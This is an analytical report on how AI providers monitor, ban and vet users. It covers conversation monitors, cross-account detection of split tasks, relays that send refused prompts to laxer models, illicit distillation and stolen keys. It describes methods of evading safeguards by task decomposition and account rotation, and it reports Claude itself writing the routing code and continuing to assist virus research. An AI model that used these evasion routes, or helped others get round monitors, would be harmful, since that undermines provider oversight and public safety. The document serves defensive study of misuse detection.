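| All the tasks in the conversation so far, taken together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The model's latest action, in the light of the conversation so far | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that a first step picks out of the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Memory helps. The monitor without it misses more than a fifth of the split tasks, while the three with memory miss about one in twenty. The monitor without memory still catches most of them, probably because the model in these transcripts eventually does something openly harmful, such as emailing stolen passwords. If that last step happened outside the provider's service, all four monitors would have less evidence to use.

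A flag is well timed if it comes between the model's first harmful step and the completion of the user's goal. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation. These early flags still have some value, because the same monitors flag few harmless conversations. But a reviewer who opened the conversation at that moment might find nothing that justified stopping it. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best threshold for the transcripts they were scoring. When they fixed thresholds in advance, the figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

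Most monitors that judged the model's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the user got no help, and they warn that a monitor is a form of surveillance. But an investigator looking for someone like the actor in GTG-30006 might want these flags. Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on whether the provider uses it to interrupt the user or to decide which accounts to watch.

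A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message has to process 5,050 messages' worth of text for 100 messages of equal length, instead of 100, unless it can reuse earlier computation. This intrudes less on privacy than other kinds of record, because the monitor needs the text only during the conversation. It could therefore work under zero data retention, but it would have no record of earlier sessions when the user opened a new one.

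A provider can also keep a record that follows the user from one session to the next. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, confirmed that splitting a task can get models to help with work they would otherwise refuse, and then tested a defence that works as follows:

1. A classifier scores every prompt for how harmful it looks.
2. The system keeps up to 30 of each user's highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
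3. When the user sends a new prompt, a language model reads the stored ones together and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If the answer is yes, the system denies the user's later requests.

Storing the most suspicious prompts works better than storing the most recent ones, because on a busy account harmless requests soon push the older prompts out of a fixed window.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that read one prompt at a time scored 0.89 on jailbreaks but only 0.76 on split tasks, even after training on examples of split tasks. Adding the stored prompts raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.79 when a small model judged them, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the much larger Llama-3-70B. A record of a user's prompts is therefore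 of limited use unless the model reading it can connect the prompts to one another.

An AUC of 0.86 means the detector ranks a harmless case above a malicious one in about 14% of pairs. If malicious users were rare, most of the users it flagged would be innocent. The detector also did worse when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's activity, which is probably common among people who also use a model for their ordinary jobs.

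The defence needs only a little storage and one extra model call for each prompt. Keeping 30 prompts is a greater privacy risk than it may seem, because the system deliberately keeps the most alarming things each person has typed. For a nurse, these might be questions about overdoses. A provider that has promised zero data retention can't keep such a list unless the customer stores it or holds the encryption keys.

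### Many accounts at one provider

A record of each user is useful only if each person has one account. In GTG-54006, a single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. The operator's program requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts every time. Anthropic built detection around the operation's behaviour in case the operator returned. A routine this rigid is presumably easy to recognise across accounts, because it stays the same when the operator switches accounts.

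Investigators can also link accounts through the infrastructure they share. Anthropic linked two groups of accounts this way in GTG-14022, a Chinese operation that wrote government briefings on dissidents, and had high confidence that both belonged to the same actor. This kind of link requires connection data rather than the text of conversations, and it is weaker when more people use the same infrastructure. In another investigation, Anthropic found that two Chinese surveillance operations had connected through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Unrelated customers of the VPN could use the same exit point, so this match is fairly weak evidence on its own.

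Sometimes only one of the linked accounts contains anything suspicious. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for a swarm of armed drones, and eight contained only ordinary freelance work. Nothing in those eight would have led a system that groups conversations by meaning to put them with the ninth. After linking the accounts, investigators also had to look through a good deal of legitimate work to find out what each one was for.

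The opposite problem arises when several people use one account. A monitor that treated the reseller relay in the poxvirus case as one person could mistake its customers' unrelated requests for parts of a single plan. Stolen credentials can cause the same problem. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist's requests were therefore mixed with those of the keys' rightful owners.

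The 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues describes a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts and, unlike Clio, has to decide before the user gets the answer. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the conversation into an embedding and adds it to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Comparing a request with a summary of each group is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

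Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations. When their combined scores pass a threshold, or when a new request looks suspicious on its own, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request. Several mildly suspicious requests from different accounts can therefore trigger a review together, even if none would alone. The system rarely runs this second model, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

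Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyber campaigns among real and artificial records of harmless use. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the new monitor detected 81% to 87% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor detected 75%, with a false positive rate of 2.7%. At a hundred to one, with both monitors at a false positive rate of 1.47%, the new monitor detected 65.8% of campaigns and the standard one 55%.

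The gain is moderate, and the test favors the monitor in two ways. It counts a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses at least one harmful request, by which point the attackers may already have most of the help they wanted. Real traffic probably contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as the harmless share grows.

The researchers also let six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attack it for two months. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version checks across several related groups and removes duplicates. It also turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts.

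This monitor raises unusual privacy concerns. It stores suspicious material from many users and has a model read strangers' conversations side by side. It may refuse someone's request partly because of what other people asked, and a reviewer who opened only that person's conversation wouldn't find the reason.

A more basic limit applies when each part of the work looks ordinary. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that gets harmless requests from several accounts it can't connect. The provider's records look the same whether the accounts belong to strangers or to one person who will combine the answers, so no model, however good, can tell the two cases apart from those records.

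Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 forbidden programming projects and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of those legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the projects or exceeded these limits. Even under favourable assumptions, an ideal defender who knew exactly which pieces each project needed would have had to block about 17.5% of the legitimate requests to stop every project.

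The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues' monitor works because the parts of a campaign usually resemble each other or look slightly suspicious, while Sun and colleagues study parts that do neither. Real operations fall between these cases, and the Bangladeshi one was very repetitive. When the parts show neither sign, a provider needs evidence from outside the conversations, such as a reliable link between accounts and people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger identity checks make a service less accessible and less private.

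### Several providers

A provider sees only its own part of a project that uses several companies' models, even if it knows every customer by name. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude, a smaller model from another company that suggested replies to its paid workers, and an image model that made the profile pictures. The company behind the image model might have seen only requests for portraits. Some of the threat actors OpenAI has described also used several companies' models.

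Users may also go to another provider when the first one refuses. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could help develop vaccines but also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators found that such requests normally went through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. When the platform received prompts that Claude would refuse, it sent them to a competitor's model.

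Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked every exchange tied to the application, but this didn't stop the scientists from getting the help elsewhere. When a relay switches providers like this, the second company answers the request without knowing that the first refused it. The relay can also make the stricter company's figures look better. Once it stops sending prompts that Claude is likely to refuse, Anthropic blocks fewer requests even though the research continues.

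The platform also reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content from later review. Its developers were less careful when they worked on the platform itself, and used Claude through other accounts outside that service. There they described scientists as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows about the operation from those accounts. Claude later wrote much of the code that sent biology prompts to more permissive models, because the developers presented the job as a fix for unnecessary refusals.

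Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners, and Claude kept helping to edit the virus research. Anthropic concludes that it needs to retain some data as well as check who its biology users are. The case supports that conclusion for Anthropic's own models, but retaining data wouldn't have let Anthropic see what the competitor's model answered.

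Other evidence suggests that determined users look for the models with the weakest safeguards. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that was trying to copy American models' cyber abilities, first targeted Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, they gave up on it and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. A strict safeguard on one model therefore protects the public less when a similarly capable model with looser safeguards is available.

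Companies can get some of the information they lack by sharing what they find. Anthropic gave the other providers in the dating-app case details of how the studio had used their models. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban. The tip led Anthropic to an account that was producing Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like the views of ordinary citizens.

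A company can take part in these exchanges without handing over whole conversations. An address, an account name or a description of the operation's routine may be enough for the recipient to search its own records, if it has kept them. If the first company has misjudged someone, sharing can lead other services to repeat the mistake. Sharing also works only between companies that know something is wrong, and a company that received only the harmless parts of the work may have nothing to report.

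### Work that runs on a downloaded model

When part of a project runs on a downloaded model, a provider can sometimes see that another model is involved. In GTG-17002, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for choosing which radars and air-defence sites to jam or attack, and connected it to a model running on an internal network. Because Claude was helping with the project, Anthropic could see the connection, but not what the internal model did with the software.

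Banning an account also has less effect once the user can continue offline. The Yemeni cell had already built a weapons simulation toolkit that ran without Claude or any other outside service. Anthropic could cut off further engineering help, but the cell could still use what it had finished.

The clearest case is GTG-50027, in which a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks and to write a dossier on any phone number, without requiring a court order. Anthropic could see the engineering work because the consultant did it with Claude. The finished platform runs on the agency's premises with local models, so its searches and dossiers never reach Anthropic. Banning the consultant ended Claude's part in the design, but the platform kept running.

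## Banning accounts, returning users and appeals

Banning an account only prevents the user from getting more help through it. The consultant in Mali, for example, had already finished the surveillance platform when Anthropic closed the account. A banned user who still needs the model may open another account, and companies can also ban the wrong person. They therefore also use several milder sanctions, and have to decide how much evidence each sanction requires.

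### From a warning to a ban on an organisation

In spring 2026, Anthropic's usage policy allowed for throttling (limiting how much someone can use the model), suspension and permanent termination, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). The company can also just warn a user.

A warning does little damage if the company is mistaken. It suits someone like a marketing assistant who asks for fifty glowing customer reviews without realising that the policy forbids fake ones. But a warning also alerts malicious users that the company has noticed them, and they may become more careful.

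Throttling mostly hurts operations that depend on volume. The fake dating apps, for example, could hardly have run at a hundredth of their normal speed. But someone who needs a single dangerous answer would barely notice the limit. For that person, it makes more sense to restrict what the model will help with, as OpenAI does for users it has flagged as high-risk.

A suspension stops all use during an investigation and can be lifted by the company, while a ban is meant to last. The strongest sanction is to ban a whole organisation, which prevents a banned user's colleague from continuing the same work under another login.

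The evidence a company needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a user is malicious, *H* the harm that acting would prevent if so, and *L* the loss to the user if not. Acting does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a malicious user does 4 units of good, while suspending an innocent user for a week does 1 unit of harm and permanently banning one does 6. The company should then suspend anyone who is more than 20% likely to be malicious, but ban only above 60%. It would suspend a user who is 50% likely to be malicious, like the one with two unrelated warning signs in the network-scanner example. A week without access could ruin a business whose own product runs on the model, so the threshold for suspending that business should be about as high as the threshold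 for banning it.

### Watching an account before closing it

A company sometimes has good reason to delay a ban even when it is sure that an account has broken its rules. If it closes one account immediately, the operator learns which account was found and can move to others that the company hasn't found. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that it tries to trace the accounts of resale networks to a particular organisation instead of banning them one at a time, so that it can act against all of them.

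Investigators can also learn what a project is for from continued use. After Anthropic banned the platform that served virologists in unsupported countries, the operator returned and was soon developing it through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic learned more from this later activity than from the original case. Investigators saw research materials suggesting that the virus work went beyond a funding proposal, and found that the developers had built a test to make sure sensitive prompts went to a more permissive model. Anthropic doesn't say that it left any of these accounts open on purpose.

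While investigators were learning this, Claude kept editing the scientists' documents. Delaying a ban is easiest to defend when the model's help is minor and investigators have a realistic chance of finding more accounts or victims. It would be very hard to defend for the Yemeni cell, which was asking Claude why its test rocket had failed. A company can reduce the risk by watching an account while the model refuses the more dangerous requests, although an unusual run of refusals may alert the user.

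### When a ban comes too late

A single Claude subscriber (GTG-50027) developed the Malian platform, Lakana 360. Besides writing dossiers on phone numbers, it was designed to recognise people by voice when they changed SIM cards, flag those who used encryption, and match individuals against the national biometric register. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

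The ban didn't stop the platform, but it may hinder the repairs and updates that software on this scale needs. The consultant could get help with those from another company's model, though, or from the local models the platform already uses.

Anthropic intervened earlier in another surveillance case, GTG-54009. In June 2026, it banned an account that was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leanings. The account's owner worked for, or as part of, S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the system's later stages against real targets.

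The two cases differ mainly in timing. A ban has to come before such a system is finished, but the dating apps needed a new answer from Claude for every message, so a ban could interrupt them at any time if the studio had no other accounts.

### Copying models through fake accounts

Some operators have thousands of other accounts. The largest known examples are companies that use Claude's answers to train competing models. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and it is common and legitimate when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic forbids it without permission and calls large covert campaigns "illicit distillation".

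These campaigns usually go through a proxy service, which opens accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards, or uses keys stolen from real customers. The company sends questions through these accounts, saves the answers and as much of the model's reasoning as it can get, and trains its own model on them. The questions may be ordinary programming tasks that break the rules only because the company plans to train a model on the answers.

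In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of this kind of copying. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*, reports that they used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

All three appear again in Anthropic's September report. The company counted over 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 23 million by Moonshot between May and July. MiniMax, according to the report, had set up a proxy service through a shell company that didn't disclose its owner. Better detection may account for part of the increase, but the exposure in February and any accompanying bans hadn't kept these companies out.

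The biggest campaign was GTG-16005, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the campaign's peak, the operators made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and they made more than 151 million in total from May to July. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

Bans are weak against this kind of operator because accounts are cheap and interchangeable. If the operators already have replacements, closing 5,000 accounts may do little more than interrupt them and waste the money they spent on those accounts. Closing both pools of accounts together would have done more, but Anthropic would have had to find the second pool first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were buying access from the same proxy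 networks. Taking down a shared network therefore disrupts several customers at once, but sharing also makes it harder to tell which customer is using a given account.

Anthropic also tries to make Claude's answers less useful to anyone copying them. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less valuable as training material than the full reasoning. Unlike a ban, this works on accounts that Anthropic hasn't identified, but it also prevents honest users from reading the full reasoning.

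In October 2026, Anthropic filed the document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in the filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, before it restricted or closed their accounts. It also warned investors that some of these customers may come back through replacement accounts.

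That estimate covers only the customers Anthropic has caught, and it may change as the company discovers more. It also doesn't measure malicious use, since a reseller serving ordinary programmers in an unsupported country breaks the rules too. But it shows that strict enforcement costs Anthropic a noticeable amount of money, which gives the company a financial reason to enforce its rules slowly. Anthropic expanded its enforcement systems in August and September and expects the share to shrink.

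### Stolen keys and innocent customers

An API key works for anyone who has it, and the provider sees the activity under the name of the customer who owns the key. Anthropic describes a trade in which criminals collect keys that companies accidentally left in public code or apps, or steal them from infected computers. Brokers pass the keys to resellers, who use each one until it stops working. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing and shifts suspicion to its owner.

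In one case, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another (GTG-50020), a Russian-speaking criminal broke into a company that supplies AI services, stole its keys to several providers' models, and immediately switched to using those keys for the attacks. A follow-up campaign targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from customers and never got into its own systems.

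Suppose an attacker uses a hospital's stolen API key to probe a retailer's network. It is usually better for the provider to disable just that key and call the hospital, which can create a new one once it understands what happened. Banning the hospital would punish a victim and might cut off a service that doctors rely on, while the attacker would switch to another key. Doing nothing would let the attack continue.

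Resetting stolen login details can fail if the thief still has access to the customer's systems. Anthropic found criminals who posed as a discount seller of AI access and got people to install software that stole their login details. When a victim or provider reset them, the software stole the new details too. A provider that saw the same account misused again after a reset might conclude that its owner had lied about the theft.

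Group GTG-50021 sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly supplied a different model, and it stole its customers' Anthropic credentials in the process. Some of those customers presumably knew that buying access at an unofficial discount broke the rules. That would justify a warning, but it doesn't make them responsible for what the thieves did with their accounts.

### How far a ban should reach

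When investigators link several accounts, they have to decide which to close. GTG-27005, a group of Russian freelancers, used only one of its nine accounts to develop a drone swarm. The group had opened the accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, and started on the swarm in mid-May. The software was meant to let drones choose targets, including people, and detonate their explosives without a human decision.

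Anthropic writes that in its weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the people involved, so it evidently banned the other eight too. The main argument for this is that someone with several accounts can switch to another the same afternoon, so a ban that leaves eight open does little to stop them. A provider that bans people for what they do, and not just for what they did on one account, also has no reason to leave their other accounts open.

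Both arguments assume that the same people controlled all nine accounts. Anthropic describes a small team that did a mix of civilian and military work, but doesn't say how many members the team had or who used which account. If one member took on the drone project and another only built websites for shops, closing the web developer's account prevents little unless the drone developer would have used it too.

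The freelancers were in Russia and had hidden their location, so all nine accounts broke Anthropic's regional rules regardless of what their owners used them for. If a similar team were in a supported country, Anthropic would have to decide whether working alongside a weapons developer is enough for a ban.

The risk of error also grows with each account a company adds to a ban. If each link to the eight other accounts had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all eight were right would be about 43% (0.9^8). So even when the evidence for each account seems strong, a company that bans a large group can ban an innocent person. The company could reasonably close the account with the drone work first and suspend the others until someone has checked who uses them.

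Bans on real companies raise the same problem on a larger scale. In an April 2026 forum post titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a company reported that its entire staff had lost access to Claude and that it didn't know why. Its employees wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban. The author objected that one disgruntled employee or careless intern could get a whole business banned.

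This is a good argument against banning a company automatically for what one employee does, but it is much weaker when the company itself is the wrongdoer. The dating-app studio's staff were doing their jobs, and banning only them would have let their employer assign the work to someone else. Anthropic banned the studio's organisations as well as accounts held by its employees. The decision to ban a company should depend on whether the person was acting for it. Asking management is often the easiest way to find out, unless there is reason to think that management is involved.

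The forum post gives one side of the story. The company may have broken a rule without knowing it, or left something out.

### The ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months on its Transparency Hub. The table combines the updates from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as share of appeals | Overturned as share of bans |
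|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year. It gives no reason for the increase alongside the figures. The expansion of enforcement it described to investors came in August and September, too late to be the cause. Possible causes include growth in users and a campaign against fake accounts.

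The published cases of model copying account for very few of the bans. Anthropic has counted roughly 36,000 fake accounts in these cases, including the 24,000 from February and the first Alibaba pool. Even if it had banned all of them in those six months, they would make up about 0.3% of the total. Proxy networks that serve ordinary customers may be far larger.

Appeals rose almost as fast as bans, from 52,000 to 398,000, which suggests that many of the additional bans affected people who wanted their accounts back. If nearly all of those bans had hit throwaway accounts, appeals should have grown much more slowly, because someone with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest the loss of one. However, some operators of fake accounts may also appeal in bulk.

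Besides malicious users, the totals include people in unsupported countries and accounts opened with stolen cards or false names. They also may not cover the same things in all four periods. In both 2025 updates, Anthropic named only its usage policy as grounds for action. In January 2026 it added the terms of service and regional rules. It may have widened its count, or just described the old one more fully.

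OpenAI's threat reports count disrupted networks, not accounts. A network can contain a handful of accounts or several thousand, so readers can't use that count to tell whether OpenAI bans more or fewer people than Anthropic.

### Why the figures don't give the rate of wrongful bans

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have been making more mistakes, but the share would also rise if its reviewers became more careful or more forgiving, even if the original decisions were no worse than before. Banned users also choose whether to appeal, so those who do aren't a representative sample. Some guilty users appeal because they have nothing to lose, and some innocent ones switch to a competitor instead.

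Dividing successful appeals by all bans gives 0.37%, but that treats everyone who didn't appeal, and everyone whose appeal failed, as rightly banned. The real number depends on two things that Anthropic doesn't publish. If *a* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, *g* is the share of those appeals that succeed, and no rightly banned user wins, then

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (*a* × *g*)

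The published totals are consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans. If 80% of wrongly banned users appealed and 95% of them succeeded, the 42,000 overturned bans would imply about 55,000 wrongful bans, or 0.5% of the total. If only 5% appealed and 70% of them succeeded, the same 42,000 would imply 1.2 million, or more than 10%.

Decisions on appeals also come some time after the bans, so some of the bans overturned in early 2026 may date from 2025. The company could also reasonably restore an account whose ban was correct on the evidence at the time, for instance if the owner later proves that someone had stolen the key.

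A better estimate would come from having experienced reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed, without telling them the original decision. They could often establish the facts for bans based on location or a stolen card, but for purpose-based rules they would face the same ambiguity as the first reviewer, so the result would partly measure how often reviewers agree.

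Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, so by its own judgement tens of thousands of account holders should have kept or regained their access. The totals don't show how long these people waited for the reversal.

### Notice and appeal

A user can't challenge a ban properly without knowing what it is for. In a useful notice, the provider would name the rule, describe the conduct in general terms, and say whether a person or only software had reviewed the case. Providers can legitimately withhold some details that a real attacker could use to avoid detection next time, but that doesn't justify withholding the rule itself. For example, telling someone that they were banned for using Claude from an unsupported country reveals hardly anything about how the company found out.

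The company in the April forum post had filled in the appeal form and was still waiting a day and a half later. A careful review can easily take longer, but that is a long wait for a business that has stopped working. The company also paid separately for API access, which had the same administrators. Its API keys still worked and it still received a renewal bill, but the administrators couldn't see its usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses.

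*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the developer site dev.to, argues that companies should worry less about whether a provider may suspend them than about whether a suspension handles access, administration, appeals and billing consistently. Inconsistency also weakens enforcement. The suspended company could still use the API, so the ban would not have stopped it from causing harm if it was malicious. It was also still paying for a service that nobody there could supervise, a problem if it was innocent. At a minimum, a provider could leave one administrator with access to bills, security settings and the appeal.

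Companies also need staff to review appeals. Anthropic received about 280 appeals a day in the second half of 2025 and about 2,200 a day in the first half of 2026. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each, the 2026 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 70 people for six months. Reviewers need access to the conversations and account records behind the ban, since someone who sees only the appeal form has to guess. Rerunning the software that made the original decision would add little, because it would probably repeat any mistake it made.

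### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets minimum standards for some of these decisions. Under Article 17, a hosting service, which stores information that users provide, generally has to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, and how to contest it. Under Articles 20 and 21, larger online platforms, which also make users' content available to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, involve a person in deciding them, and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement.

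It is less clear how far these protections cover a user banned over a private chatbot conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act, but its overview doesn't list them. For those features, the company describes automated detection, a way for users to report problems, and action against accounts that break the rules. If a conversation falls outside them, the user may not have the Act's rights to be given reasons and to complain, despite still losing the account.

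The overview covers only Claude.ai from May to December 2025, so it leaves out customers who use Claude through the API. A mistaken ban on one of them can shut down a product that their own customers depend on.

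## Checking who the user is

A ban does little to stop someone who can open another account under a different name, and a classifier that blocks exploit development also blocks penetration testers. A provider can reduce both problems by knowing who its customers are. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore built trusted access programmes, which loosen restrictions for users whose identity and work the company has checked.

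OpenAI began with a pilot in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" doesn't show why the user is asking, so the company asks for evidence about the person.

Anthropic started two programmes in the spring. Project Glasswing gave the company's strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos, to organisations that secure critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic merged them on October 6, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which also says the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". A defender who needs much more than code review therefore now has to apply.

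### Anthropic's three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
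| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | A second proof of identity at login; API keys replaced weekly | Login that resists phishing, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer in October | None |

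Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. To get Defense Access, applicants then only have to describe their security work, confirm the security controls and accept the terms.

Red Team Access requires evidence that Anthropic can check. A penetration testing firm needs one strong credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and proof of recent work, such as a client reference. A company's in-house team has to document its security programme and its testers' experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

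Applicants for Specialized Access must also show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what they can't do under Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep zero data retention for internal work. Every tier still forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Every tier also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, whatever the user's credentials.

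How much the safeguards block depends heavily on the user's tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt without verification, 46 tasks with Defense Access, and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. For Red Team members, Anthropic therefore relies almost entirely on vetting and later monitoring to stop the misuse that classifiers block for everyone else.

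### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme now goes by the name Daybreak. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* covers the August launch of its two levels, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Red is for authorised attacks and controlled research into flaws. What a level unlocks depends on the model:

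| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
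| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so verification currently gives them no benefit on OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes Mythos, but the safeguards still stop most offensive work.

Individual applicants to Daybreak must be adults with a paid plan. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI verifies their identity through a company called Persona, using a government ID, bank-style customer checks, and signals such as the health of the user's device. Individuals also had to register a physical security key by October 1, a month later than OpenAI first announced. The key holds a login secret that can't be copied, so a thief who tricks the user into revealing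 a password still can't log in.

Organisations go through a separate review. After approval, OpenAI applies the looser safeguards only once an administrator enables them, and in its coding tool users must also switch them on. All members accept a Cyber Abuse Policy that is more specific than the general ban on malicious cyber activity. It forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". OpenAI treats zero data retention as a separate decision, whereas Anthropic makes data retention a general condition.

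### Three applicants with the same exploit

Suppose an independent researcher, a penetration testing firm and an impostor each ask for help testing an exploit for a hospital's record-keeping software. Without verification, the AI company would block all three.

The researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access. Van de Meer, a German blogger who reports flaws to the owners of affected systems, applied in September after Opus 5.5's safeguards interrupted one of his sessions, as he describes in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026). He showed an official ID, filled in a form about his work, and offered his blog and public profiles as evidence. He supports the restriction and writes that he would have worried more if there were none.

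Confirming that the flaw is real, on the researcher's own copy of the software, is Defense work. Developing a new exploit requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. This is partly a step backwards for individuals, because the older single-level programme, which Van de Meer applied to with a private account, listed basic penetration testing and red teaming among its uses. But individuals can now use Mythos. At OpenAI, the researcher would buy a security key, pass the identity check, and probably get Blue and fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol. Neither approval would allow a test on the hospital's live system without the hospital's permission.

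The firm would apply for Red Team Access, and could use Defense Access during the review if it qualified. But Anthropic's approval initially covers only a company's own systems, so the firm would need a second approval, for a managed service, to work for the hospital. That takes about another week. The hospital would then receive finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, and would not use the model directly.

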